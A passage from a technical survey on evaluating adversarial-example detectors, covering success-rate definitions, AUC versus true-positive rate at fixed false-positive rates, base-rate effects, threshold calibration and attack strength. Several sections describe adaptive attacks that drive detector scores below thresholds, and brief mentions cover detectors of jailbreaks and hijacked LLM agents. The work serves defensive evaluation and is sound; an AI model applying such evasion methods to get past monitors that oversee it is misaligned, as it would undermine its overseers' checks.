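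For attack B the bound is 5% + 50% + 5% = 60%, although the system fails on at most 50 + 40 + 50 = 140 images, or 14%. Tramèr calls the bound quite pessimistic because it can count one image several times, for instance when the classifier mislabels a clean image and the detector also flags it. For attack B, more of the overestimate comes from the FNR, which is the share of misses among images that fooled the classifier. The bound applies this rate to every image, as if the attack always fooled the classifier.

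The bound can also be too low when the FNR comes from a fixed set of attacks. The definition takes the maximum over every altered image within the budget, including those that an adaptive attack would find. If the evaluator measures the FNR on attacks that ignore the detector, the sum limits the failures only under those attacks, and better attacks may cause more. Tramèr, who applied the bound to published detectors, had to treat such results as approximations of the worst case.

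Even an adaptive test may underestimate the FNR. Tramèr's survey includes a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues that had a clean error of 5% and, against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4, an FNR of at most 19% at an FPR of at most 20%. Under the bound, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 100 − (5 + 19 + 20) = 56%. Tramèr finds this implausibly high, given what the best ordinary classifiers achieve, and suspects that the attack was too weak.

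### Which images to count

A detector's measured detection rate depends on whether the denominator includes attacks that fail to change the label. Xu and colleagues found that their detector flagged 98.15% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST but only 20.00% of failed ones. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 84.53% and 22.22%. The gap makes sense because the detector flags images whose predictions change when it simplifies them, and a failed attack shifts the prediction less.

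Pooling successful and failed adversarial examples can distort a comparison between detectors. At an FPR of 0.40% on MNIST, Xu and colleagues' detector flagged 78.75% of successful examples but 69.08% of all examples. MagNet, an earlier detector that they tested on the same images, flagged 95.61% of successful examples and 91.77% of all examples. Including the failures therefore lowered the first detector's rate by almost ten points and MagNet's by about four. On CIFAR-10, where fewer attacks failed, including them changed the rates by one point or less. Xu and colleagues left failed examples out of their AUC figures because they considered it unclear what a detector should do with them.

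The joint success rate avoids this problem. An attack that fails to fool the classifier counts in the denominator but not in the numerator, whether or not the detector flags it.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count images that the system rejects. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, divide by the number of images for which the system accepts at least one version within the budget. For example, in a test set of 1,000 images, the system might accept and correctly label 900 clean images. The attacker can get a wrong label accepted on 300 of these and fails on the other 600. For the remaining 100 images, the system rejects every version within the budget, including the clean one.

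| Measure | Failures | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' error on altered images | 300 | 1,000 | 30.0% |
| Stutz and colleagues' thresholded robust error | 300 | 900 | 33.3% |
| Tramèr's robust risk with detection | 400 | 1,000 | 40.0% |

Every row describes the same system. Stutz and colleagues keep their denominator close to the full test set by choosing a threshold that rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. With a threshold that rejected more of these images, the three measures could differ widely.

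### Any wrong label or a chosen one

The attacker's goal can change the success rate more than the choice of denominator does. Xu and colleagues tested their MNIST detector against an adaptive attack by He and colleagues, starting from the same 100 digits for each goal. The attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on 68% of the digits when any wrong label counted, 44% when the target was the next digit up, and 24% when the target was the label with the lowest predicted probability.

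Which goal to use depends on what the evaluator is trying to establish. Athalye and colleagues point out that targeted attacks are harder to carry out and untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. A researcher who breaks a detector with targeted attacks has therefore shown that untargeted attacks can break it too, since an attacker who can get a chosen label can also get some wrong label. Bryniarski and colleagues chose targets at random for this reason. A designer who reports only that targeted attacks failed has not shown that the detector resists untargeted ones, so publishing the 24% above by itself would make the detector look stronger than it is.

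On ImageNet, a successful untargeted attack may mean little because some of its 1,000 classes are so similar. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a German shepherd that the classifier labels as a Doberman. They used targeted attacks with randomly chosen target classes on ImageNet and untargeted attacks on the smaller datasets.

An evaluator can also get an untargeted result from a targeted attack by running it once for each wrong class and counting the image as a success if any run succeeds. On a ten-class problem, this takes nine runs per image.

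### The worst attack for each image

Evaluators usually run several attacks, and some report a success rate for each one or an average over all of them. A real attacker can pick the best result for each image, so the rate that reflects this threat counts an image as lost if any attack produces a version of it that fools both the classifier and the detector.

Stutz and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), trains a classifier to assign low confidence to altered images. It then rejects any input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold, so the classifier's confidence serves as the detector. They tested CCAT on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, using seven attack methods and 84 restarts in total.

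Against CCAT, the best single attack run caused an accepted error on 23.6% of images, and the second best on 13.7%. Counting every image on which at least one run succeeded raised the figure to 39.1%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training and the same kind of threshold, the same change raised the figure only from 52.1% to 56.0%. CCAT's lead therefore fell from 28.5 points to 16.9.

The per-image figure still covers only the attacks the evaluator ran. Stutz and colleagues reported an error of 7.4% for CCAT on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.3. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) later tested CCAT with stronger attacks at the same budget and reported 16.8%. The second figure also counts clean digits that the system rejects, but these probably account for only one or two percentage points.

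In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to detection rates. They attack each image with a range of methods and four loss functions, discard the attempts that don't fool the classifier, and count the image as detected only if the detector flags every remaining attempt. The standard loss pushes the image towards a wrong class. Another, based on Gini impurity, pushes it to where the classifier is least certain. The other two reward any large shift in the classifier's probabilities.

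A detector by Feinman and colleagues combines the classifier's uncertainty with a measure of how typical the input is. On CIFAR-10, under limits on the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), its average AUC was between 69.8% and 74.3% against each loss separately. When it had to flag every successful attempt, its AUC fell to 50.9%, about the same as flagging at random.

In the same test, Xu and colleagues' detector had an AUC of about 93% against three of the losses and 73.5% against Gini impurity. When it had to flag all the attempts, its AUC was 75.4%, higher than against Gini impurity alone, even though this requirement was stricter. Granese and colleagues explain that this can happen because an image drops out of a single-attack test if that attack fails on it, but stays in the combined test if another attack succeeds.

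Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 images and the detector misses 12 of those, for a TPR of 70%. A second attack fools the classifier on all 100, and the detector misses 5, all among the same 12. In the combined test the detector misses 12 images out of 100, so its TPR rises to 88% even though the system is no safer. The joint success rate over the 100 images is 12% for the first attack, 5% for the second and 12% for the two together. Because its denominator is fixed, this rate can never fall when the evaluator adds an attack, which is a good reason to prefer it.

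None of the attackers in *MEAD* knows about the detector, so its results are the worst case for a zero-knowledge attacker with many methods. An adaptive attack could succeed more often.

### A fixed budget or an average distance

Some evaluators find the smallest change to each image that fools both the classifier and the detector, and report the average, instead of fixing a perturbation budget. In Yin and colleagues' main detection result, the mean L2 distance an attacker needs rose from 3.68 for the best earlier method to 5.65 for theirs on MNIST, and from 1.1 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

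An average distance can hide images that are easy to attack. Suppose attacks on one detector need a distance of 1 for half the images and 9 for the rest, while attacks on another need 5 for every image. Both have a mean of 5, but an attacker with a budget of 3 beats the first detector on half the images and the second on none.

The remedy is to plot the joint success rate against the budget. If D is the smallest distance at which an attack on an image fools both the classifier and the detector, the success rate at budget ε is the share of images with D ≤ ε. The mean of D is the area between this curve and the 100% line, so the curve gives the average and also shows how D varies across images.

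Average distortion also becomes less meaningful as it grows. The mean of 5.65 on MNIST is well above 3.81, the distance at which people begin to notice the changes, according to Carlini and Wagner. Tramèr objects to an MNIST evaluation with an L2 budget of 8.9 because that exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can turn a 3 into an 8.

Xu and colleagues obtained success rates from 24% to 68% with the adaptive attack, but they set no limit on the size of the change and considered many of the resulting digits unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, the untargeted rate dropped to 1% and both targeted rates to zero. However, the attack is designed to keep the L2 distance small, not to stay within a limit on individual pixels, so an attack designed for an L∞ budget of 0.3 might well do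 better.

### Rejecting a harmless change

In every measure above, the attacker gets no credit when the system rejects an altered image. Researchers disagree about whether that is right when the change is tiny and the classifier would have given the correct label anyway.

Yin and colleagues count any altered input that the system rejects as handled correctly, regardless of how the classifier would have labeled it. One argument for this is that the operator may want to know about any tampering. Robust risk with detection uses the same rule but counts rejecting a clean image as a failure.

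Chen and colleagues object that rejecting an input can cause problems of its own. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, it may be unable to choose a response, and a person may have to step in. They also point out that robust risk with detection doesn't count rejecting a changed input as an error, however small the change. Under a literal reading of the definition, a detector could accept the exact clean images, reject everything around them and have a risk no higher than the classifier's clean error.

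CCAT comes fairly close to doing this, by design. For an image with a change of size r, Stutz and colleagues train the network to put a weight of λ on the correct class and spread the remaining 1 − λ evenly over all classes, where

λ = (1 − min(1, r/ε))^10.

The MNIST experiments use ε = 0.3. At r = 0.02, a change of about five of the 255 grey levels, λ is about 0.50, so the network learns to give the correct digit a probability of about 0.55. At r = 0.15, half of ε, λ is about 0.001, and the network should give all ten digits nearly equal probability.

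Chen and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST with a budget of 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. An attacker could still shut the system down, because for 99.30% of the digits, Chen and colleagues could find a change no larger than 0.02 that made it reject the image.

That sensitivity comes with a benefit. Because the network learns to give low confidence to unfamiliar inputs, CCAT also rejects many attacks of types it wasn't trained on. When trained only on L∞ attacks, it had an error of 29.0% under L2 attacks on SVHN, compared with 99.4% for the adversarially trained network.

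Chen and colleagues propose penalizing rejections according to how small the change was. A function c(r) sets the penalty for rejecting an image at distance r from the original. The penalty is 1 for a clean image and never rises as r grows. For each image, the attacker picks whichever is worse for the system, an accepted error with a penalty of 1 or a rejection with a penalty of c(r). The total robust loss is the average penalty over all images.

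The right cost function depends on the application, so they also define a curve that works for any of them. For α between 0 and 1, R(α) is the share of images for which the system rejects some perturbed version within distance αε or accepts a wrong label for one within ε. At α = 0, this is Tramèr's robust risk with detection. At α = 1, every rejection within the budget counts as an error. If the rejection cost is 1 up to distance αε and 0 beyond it, the total robust loss is R(α). If the cost falls linearly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance ε, the loss is the average of R(α) over α from 0 to 1.

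The table gives some of their results on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. They combined TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, with two ways of rejecting inputs. One is a confidence threshold. The other is their own consistency check, which rejects an input if a short PGD search finds a different label nearby. The last column uses the cost (1 − r/ε)², which falls gradually over the whole budget.

| System | R(0) | R(0.05) | R(0.1) | Loss with gradual cost |
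|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 16.8% | 92.6% | 100% | 94.5% |
| TRADES with confidence threshold | 6.0% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| TRADES with consistency check | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 13.0% |

CCAT's failure rate rises from 16.8% to 92.6% when rejecting a change of up to 0.015 counts as an error. Which of the other two systems does better depends on how rejections are penalized. The consistency check does better when only rejections of very small changes are penalized, and worse under the gradual penalty, because it tends to reject larger changes that the classifier could often have labelled correctly.

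That decision depends on what the attacker gains from a rejection. A malware writer gains nothing when a filter rejects the file, so R(0) is a fair measure. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign may be happy for the car to stop, and in that case the evaluator should count the rejection of slightly changed inputs as a success for the attacker. A designer who doesn't know where the detector will be used can publish the whole curve, as Chen and colleagues recommend. But the curve describes deliberate sabotage. An attacker can find a rejected image within 0.02 of nearly every digit, but that doesn't mean camera noise or file compression would set the detector off. An operator worried about those has to measure the false-positive rate on noisy and compressed images.

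## Choosing the metric and setting the threshold

Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For example, AUC is the primary metric in *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts detectors built for one neural network to work with another.

### What the AUC measures

The AUC is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random benign one, counting ties as half. It is also the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%.

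The AUC is the fraction of adversarial-benign pairs in which the adversarial input scores higher, and it equals the average TPR across thresholds set at the benign scores. Suppose three adversarial inputs score 1.6, 1.1 and 0.4, and four benign inputs score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The inputs at 1.6 and 1.1 outscore all four benign inputs and the one at 0.4 outscores two, so the adversarial input scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. Two of the three adversarial inputs score above the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6, and all three score above 0.3 and 0.1. The average TPR is therefore (2/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1)/4, which is also 10/12.

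AUC averages the TPR over all FPRs, including those no operator would accept. The invented detector from the opening example had TPRs of 45%, 80% and 95% at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 12%. Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.95, and about nine-tenths of that area comes from FPRs above 12%. Half of the FPR range is above 50%, which Bryniarski and colleagues treat as an extreme upper bound because an FPR of 50% would halve the system's accuracy.

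### Two detectors with the same AUC

Detector A reaches a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 0, and its ROC curve then rises in a straight line to (1, 1). This happens if 80% of adversarial examples score higher than every benign input and the rest have the same score distribution as benign inputs. The area under the curve is 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.90.

Detector B's curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.2, 1), then stays at 1. This happens if every adversarial example looks like an input from the highest-scoring fifth of the benign ones. The area under the curve is 0.2/2 + 0.8, which is also 0.90.

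| FPR | TPR of detector A | TPR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Average over all FPRs | 90% | 90% |

An operator who can reject one benign input in a hundred would catch 16 times as many attacks with detector A. Detector B is better above an FPR of about 17%, where the curves cross.

AUC and TPR at a low FPR can differ just as sharply in published results. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network to check the classifier's label and rejects the input if that network gives the label a low probability. When both networks were attacked together on house-number photographs, the AUC was 0.808 under PGD and 0.715 under a Carlini-Wagner-style L2 attack, while the TPR at an FPR of 1% dropped from 24.8% to 1.6%. Even at an FPR of 5%, the detector caught only 2.4% of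 the L2 examples, so it flagged a smaller share of adversarial images than of clean ones despite an AUC well above 0.5.

### Accuracy, F1 and balanced test sets

Accuracy is the share of all inputs, adversarial and benign, that the detector judges correctly. Carlini and Wagner warn that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless. On a test set with 1,000 inputs of each kind, one detector might flag 200 adversarial examples and no benign inputs, while another flags all the adversarial examples and 800 benign inputs. Both judge 1,200 of the 2,000 inputs correctly, which is 60% accuracy, but only the first is usable.

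Accuracy also depends on what fraction of the test set is attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

The F1 score leaves out correctly accepted benign inputs, which avoids that problem but creates another. It combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, with recall, which is another name for the TPR:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

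On a balanced test set, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67%. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports such a case in a comparison of detectors for models that take both images and text. The detectors were fitted to medical pictures and tested on 100 clean and 100 attacked everyday images. One flagged all 200 and scored 67%. Another caught 34 of the attacked images while flagging about two clean ones, and scored 50%. F1 ranks the first detector higher, even though it would shut the service down and an operator could find some use for the second.

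*REALIS* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, found the same bias. The detector that ranked second by F1 on one set of images had a false-positive rate of 59%. The study ran every detector at its default threshold of 0.5, where some flagged fewer than 1% of real photographs and others flagged about half. A score of 0.5 means different things for different detectors, so comparing them at that threshold partly measures how their designers scaled the scores.

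### When attacks are rare

Half of the inputs in a balanced test set are attacks, but in use the share is usually far smaller. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign inputs. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general,

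precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where p, the base rate, is the share of inputs that are attacks.

Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook p, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains it with a medical test that has these same error rates, then applies it to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a small network has a million log records and two break-ins a day. Each break-in affects ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of a break-in. Even if the software flags every such record, its FPR must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real.

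The FPR matters much more than the TPR here. Lowering the TPR from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alarms that are real from 67% to 58%, but raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to 2%. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm if half of its warnings are false.

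The next table applies the formula to the detector with TPRs of 45%, 80% and 95%.

| Operating point | Precision if half of inputs are attacks | If 1 in 100 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 45%, FPR 1% | 98% | 31% | 0.4% |
| TPR 80%, FPR 5% | 94% | 14% | 0.2% |
| TPR 95%, FPR 12% | 89% | 7% | 0.1% |

In a balanced test, even the loosest threshold seems to produce few false alarms. But when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector has a high AUC. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector had an AUC of 0.936, but only 24% of its alarms were real when 2% of the cases were attacks.

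An evaluator can't settle on one value of p, because attackers decide how often to attack and may attack more often once they find a method that works. This is a reason to publish the TPR and FPR, which don't depend on p, and let each operator calculate the precision for a plausible range of p. The minimum acceptable precision depends on what happens after an alarm. A hundred false alarms for each real one is acceptable if a website responds by asking the user for another photograph, but not if a vehicle responds by making an emergency stop.

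The operator also needs to know how often the detector makes a decision. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for tampering with a surgical robot and judges a new window of data every 227 milliseconds, or about 15,850 times per hour of surgery. At that rate, an FPR of 1% would mean about 158 false alarms an hour.

If an operator can put a rough upper limit on p, the share of inputs that are attacks, that limit can help them choose a threshold. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) calculates the combined accuracy of a classifier and detector as (1 − p) times the accuracy on clean images plus p times the accuracy on attacked ones. Under FGSM, raising the FPR from 1% to 5% increased the TPR from 58% to 87%. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 71.4% to 91.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 88.5%. With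 these figures, the 1% FPR threshold gives better overall accuracy unless attacks make up more than about 14% of inputs. This calculation weights all errors equally, so an operator who would lose far more from accepting an attack than from rejecting a customer should adjust the weights. FGSM is also a weak attack, and a stronger one could change the break-even point substantially.

### A fixed false-positive rate or the whole area

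Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve, so that readers can compare detectors. Two of the detectors they tested, both of which used a network trained to recognise adversarial examples, needed an FPR of 40% to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10. They considered that alone a failure, though it would amount to 65% accuracy on a balanced test set.

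Many papers, including Xu and colleagues', use an FPR of 5% instead, so Bryniarski and colleagues chose SR@5 as a main measure. Both figures are conventions, and neither comes from an analysis of the harm false alarms cause. At an FPR of 1%, a service that receives a million legitimate pictures a day would reject 10,000 of them. Wan and Yang (2026) aim for much lower rates in *VoteAlign*. Their detector, which guards an image classifier built on the vision-language model CLIP, flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images and caught 99.97% of successful PGD examples. The PGD attack targeted only the classifier, so this is a zero-knowledge result.

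Comparing detectors at different FPRs can be very misleading. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues' detector caught 84.5% of successful adversarial examples at an FPR of 4.9%, while the rival system MagNet caught 50.5% at an FPR of only 1.28%. When Xu and colleagues raised their threshold to match MagNet's FPR, their detector's TPR fell to 61.9% and the gap shrank from 34 points to 11.

The AUC still has advantages, especially during detector development. The RAVEN II study used it to compare many combinations of sensor data and types of tampering, because a metric that depends on a threshold would also have reflected how well the threshold suited each case, obscuring the comparison. The same paper warns that "AUC is not a deployment figure".

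Sampling noise also affects the AUC less. With 1,000 benign images, the TPR at an FPR of 1% depends on where the ten highest benign scores fall, while the AUC uses all 1,000. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) measured the difference on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training, by repeatedly drawing new samples of reference prompts. For one model, the detection rate for one family of attacks ranged from 0% to 100% across samples, while the overall AUC stayed fairly stable. The AUC is therefore better for ranking designs on limited data, but an evaluator should also report how much the detection rate varies, because anyone who deployed one of those detectors would get that unstable rate.

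The designer often doesn't know how much harm false alarms will do, and so can't justify any particular FPR. This is a better reason to publish the whole ROC curve than to report the AUC. The AUC averages the TPR over all FPRs, which gives FPRs from 90% to 100% ten times the weight of FPRs from 0 to 1%. That weighting is itself a strong assumption about the harm, and it suits almost nobody.

The partial AUC is a compromise between the full AUC and the TPR at a single FPR. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 to some limit β, and dividing it by β gives the average TPR over that range. With β at 5%, detector A averages 80.5% and detector B averages 12.5%, although their full AUCs are equal. The partial AUC is less sensitive to a few benign scores than the TPR at a single FPR, and it excludes FPRs too high to be useful.

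The evaluator still has to choose β, and results for different values aren't comparable. With β at 1%, detector B's average drops to 2.5%. A small β also requires a lot of benign data. Wan and Yang used a limit of 0.1%, so even with 100,000 clean test images, only about 100 determined the relevant part of the curve.

Some detectors don't have a single score to plot. Wan and Yang's detector raises an alarm only if a score exceeds a threshold and a separate classifier agrees. To draw a curve, they measured how far each image was past each of the two limits, scaled the two distances, and ranked images by the smaller one. Moving the threshold on this combined score changes both tests, but an operator adjusts only one of them in use. The curve therefore matches the deployed detector at its main operating point but not necessarily elsewhere. For such detectors, the TPR and FPR at a few settings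 an operator could choose are easier to interpret than the curve.

### ROC curves when the attacker chooses the scores

A detector has a different ROC curve for each attack because the attacker can influence the scores of adversarial inputs. In medical testing, by contrast, a ROC curve describes the test and the population, because patients don't adjust their blood to get a particular result.

Carlini and Wagner found that Feinman and colleagues' randomised detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST with an FPR below 1%. It caught 75% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples, but almost none of those designed to evade it. The benign images and their scores hadn't changed, so a caption such as "ROC curve of our detector" is incomplete unless it names the attack and what the attacker knew.

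Some attacks stop as soon as an image gets past a particular threshold, so their results are poor evidence of how the detector performs at other thresholds. Suppose a detector has an FPR of 5% at a threshold of 1.0, and an attacker adjusts every image until it scores 0.99. The detector catches none of them. If the evaluator reuses the same images to draw a ROC curve, the TPR jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as the threshold drops below 0.99, where the FPR is only slightly above 5%. The AUC is about 0.95, although every image evaded detection at the threshold of 1.0. An attacker who knew that the operator had lowered the threshold to 0.9 would have continued until the images scored 0.89.

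The attack by He and colleagues on Xu and colleagues' detector aims at a preselected threshold in this way. It succeeded every time against an early version with a threshold of 0.3076. The final MNIST detector had a threshold of 0.0029, so it would have caught images that scored just under the old threshold. Xu and colleagues therefore reran the attack with the new threshold and got the untargeted success rate of 68%. They attribute the drop to the much lower threshold and a different classifier. An early stop may also explain why Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector caught almost none of the L2 examples at low FPRs but still had an AUC of 0.715.

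To draw a fair curve, the evaluator needs an attack that keeps lowering the detector's score after the image has passed. Bryniarski and colleagues' selective attack works like this. At each step, it pushes the image towards the target label if the classifier doesn't yet give that label, and lowers the detector's score if it does. The evaluator saves the lowest-scoring version of each image that still gets a wrong label. Let s(x) be that score, taken over every attack and restart, and set it to infinity if no attack fooled the classifier. Then

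joint success rate at threshold τ = share of images with s(x) ≤ τ,

and plotting this against the FPR at τ gives a curve that is meaningful at every threshold, at least for the attacks in the test.

Setting s(x) to infinity for failed attacks also gives the system credit when its classifier resists an attack. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out that a standard ROC curve doesn't do this.

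Pushing the detector's score as low as possible can make it harder to keep the wrong label, so the evaluator should also run attacks that target the thresholds used in the headline results. Two attacks with similar success rates at one threshold may differ greatly at another. Against one detector that Bryniarski and colleagues tested, their two attacks succeeded 93% and 91% of the time at an FPR of 5%, but 77% and 49% of the time at an FPR of 50%.

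### An AUC below 0.5

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. A lower value means adversarial inputs tend to score as more benign than real benign inputs. If this happens under an attack that ignores the detector, the evaluator should first check whether the score's sign is reversed, since some detectors give suspicious inputs low scores.

Under an adaptive attack, a low AUC usually means the attack has pushed scores well past the point it needed to reach, as when the honeypot detector's AUC fell from 0.994 under FGSM to below 0.5. An attacker can respond to a reversed rule by raising the scores again, so reversing the score doesn't fix a detector with an AUC of 0.2, even though it would give a useful 0.8 in ordinary statistics. Flagging both unusually high and low scores doesn't help much either, since the attacker can then aim for the middle.

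An AUC of 0.3 is therefore not necessarily worse for the defender than one of 0.5. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a detector that checks the differences between neighbouring pixels for statistical traces of tampering. They had trouble lowering an image's score below that of the clean original, and the AUC was almost exactly 0.5. The attack still succeeded on 98.8% of images at an FPR of 5%.

### Setting the threshold

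The usual procedure needs no adversarial examples. The evaluator

1. collects benign inputs like those the system will receive, and splits them at random into a calibration set and a test set;
2. scores the calibration set and picks a threshold that the target share of the scores exceeds, such as the 99th percentile for an FPR of 1%;
3. fixes the threshold, then measures the FPR on the benign test set and the TPR or joint success rate on attacked images.

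Leaving adversarial examples out of the second step matters because a threshold tuned to known attacks may work only for those, and nobody knows which attacks the system will face. Choosing the threshold that maximises accuracy on a balanced set also means assuming that half of all inputs are attacks. Xu and colleagues rejected this approach because the resulting FPR could be too high for a system whose inputs are mostly benign.

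The separate test set is necessary because the threshold is chosen to make the FPR on the calibration set match the target. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds for an FPR of at most 5% on half of their legitimate images. On the other half, the FPR was 3.98% for MNIST, 4.93% for CIFAR-10 and 8.33% for ImageNet. Each half of the ImageNet set had about 450 legitimate images, so the gap between target and measurement has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the ImageNet result is more than two standard errors above the target.

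Small calibration sets often produce a threshold that is too low. With 1,000 calibration images and a threshold that ten of them exceed, the chance that the true FPR is above 1% is about 58%. Wan and Yang use a stricter rule, called Neyman-Pearson calibration, that limits this chance to a chosen value δ. They sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th score as the threshold, where k is the smallest rank r for which

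Σ (from i = r to n) C(n, i) (1 − α)^i α^(n−i) ≤ δ.

Here α is the target FPR. The true FPR can exceed α only if at least k of the n scores fall below the score that a fraction α of all benign inputs exceed. The sum is the binomial probability of this. For n = 1,000, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the rule gives k = 996, so only four calibration images may score above the threshold instead of ten, which lowers the TPR. With fewer than 299 images, no threshold meets this standard, because even the highest score has more than a 5% chance of being too low.

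The sparse-autoencoder study used 100 clean images to set its thresholds for a 2% FPR, and says this ensures that the detector flags at most 2% of clean inputs. But if two of the 100 images score above the threshold, there is about a 68% chance that the true FPR exceeds 2%. Even using the highest of the 100 scores as the threshold would leave a 13% chance.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each label the classifier can give, because typical scores differ between classes. This can prevent one class from producing most of the false alarms, but it leaves less calibration data for each threshold. They switch to a shared threshold when a class has fewer than 20 calibration images. With only 20, the 95th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores. Their overall FPRs were still close to the 5% target, between 5.1% and 5.6%, though individual classes may have varied more.

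All these calculations assume that benign inputs in deployment resemble the calibration set. The detector that flagged all 100 clean everyday images had a threshold calibrated on medical images to flag 2%. Calibrating on more medical images would not have fixed that. The same problem arises when real users write prompts unlike those in a test set. An operator should recheck the FPR on recent inputs and reset the threshold if the FPR has drifted.

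### How precisely a test measures the false-positive rate

If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 benign test inputs, the measured FPR is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The service with a million legitimate pictures a day could therefore get about 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms a day. If the detector flags none of the 1,000, the true FPR could be as high as about 0.3%. Narrowing the interval to between 0.9% and 1.1% takes about 38,000 benign inputs.

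Tests on benign images take little computation compared with adaptive attacks, so there is seldom a good reason to use only a few images. Wan and Yang's detector raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 images, which gives a confidence interval of about 0.02% to 0.04% for its false-alarm rate. The strongest earlier detector in their comparison raised 89, which gives an interval of about 0.07% to 0.11%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 images, each detector would probably have raised at most one false alarm.

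An error in the FPR changes the TPR more where the ROC curve is steep. If the true FPR could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, detector A's TPR is between 80.1% and 80.4%, while detector B's is between 2.5% and 9%. An evaluator who reports the TPR at a nominal FPR of 1% should therefore also report the measured FPR and the TPR at neighbouring thresholds.

### Combining detectors

Designers often run several detectors and reject an input if any one of them flags it. This catches more kinds of attack, but the false alarms add up. Five independent detectors with an FPR of 1% each have a combined FPR of

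1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

The combined false positive rate (FPR) is lower than it would be for independent detectors if the detectors tend to flag the same benign inputs, though never below 1%, and it rises to 5% if they never flag the same ones. Keeping the combined rate at 1% with independent detectors requires an FPR of about 0.2% for each.

Calibrating the combination as a single detector is simpler. Xu and colleagues simplify each picture in two or three ways, take the largest of the resulting scores, and set one threshold on that maximum. Because the maximum is at least as high as any single score, the threshold generally has to rise, and the TPR for a particular attack can fall. On MNIST, one smoothing method alone caught every example from one version of the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, while the combined detector caught 94%. But across all the attacks, the combined detector caught 98% of successful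 examples, compared with 78% for that smoothing method.

Requiring two detectors to agree before flagging an input has the opposite effect. Wan and Yang's second test can only cancel alarms from the first, so the FPR can't rise, and their guarantee for the first test also covers the pair. But an attacker needs to fool only one detector.

False alarms also accumulate for each user. Someone who uploads 100 ordinary pictures to a service with an FPR of 1% has a 63% chance of at least one rejection, if the errors are independent. An operator who blocks accounts after a single alarm needs a much lower FPR than one who only rejects the picture.

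## Checking that the attack in the test is strong enough

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one. Success is easier to interpret, because anyone can confirm it by checking the altered image. If an attack gets past the classifier and detector on 20 of 100 images, the system fails on at least those 20. The best possible attack might succeed on anywhere from 20 to all 100.

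*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) argues that showing the attack in an evaluation was too weak should be enough to reject a claim of robustness, because the starting assumption should be that a defence doesn't work. The paper compares such a claim to a proof that something is impossible, which mathematicians can reject by pointing to a faulty line, without proving the opposite. In adversarial machine learning, critics usually have to break a defence before anyone accepts that its evaluation was wrong.

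An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind, but it can still be badly designed and therefore weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of these defences already had an adaptive evaluation, but the new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

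### Two goals, one budget

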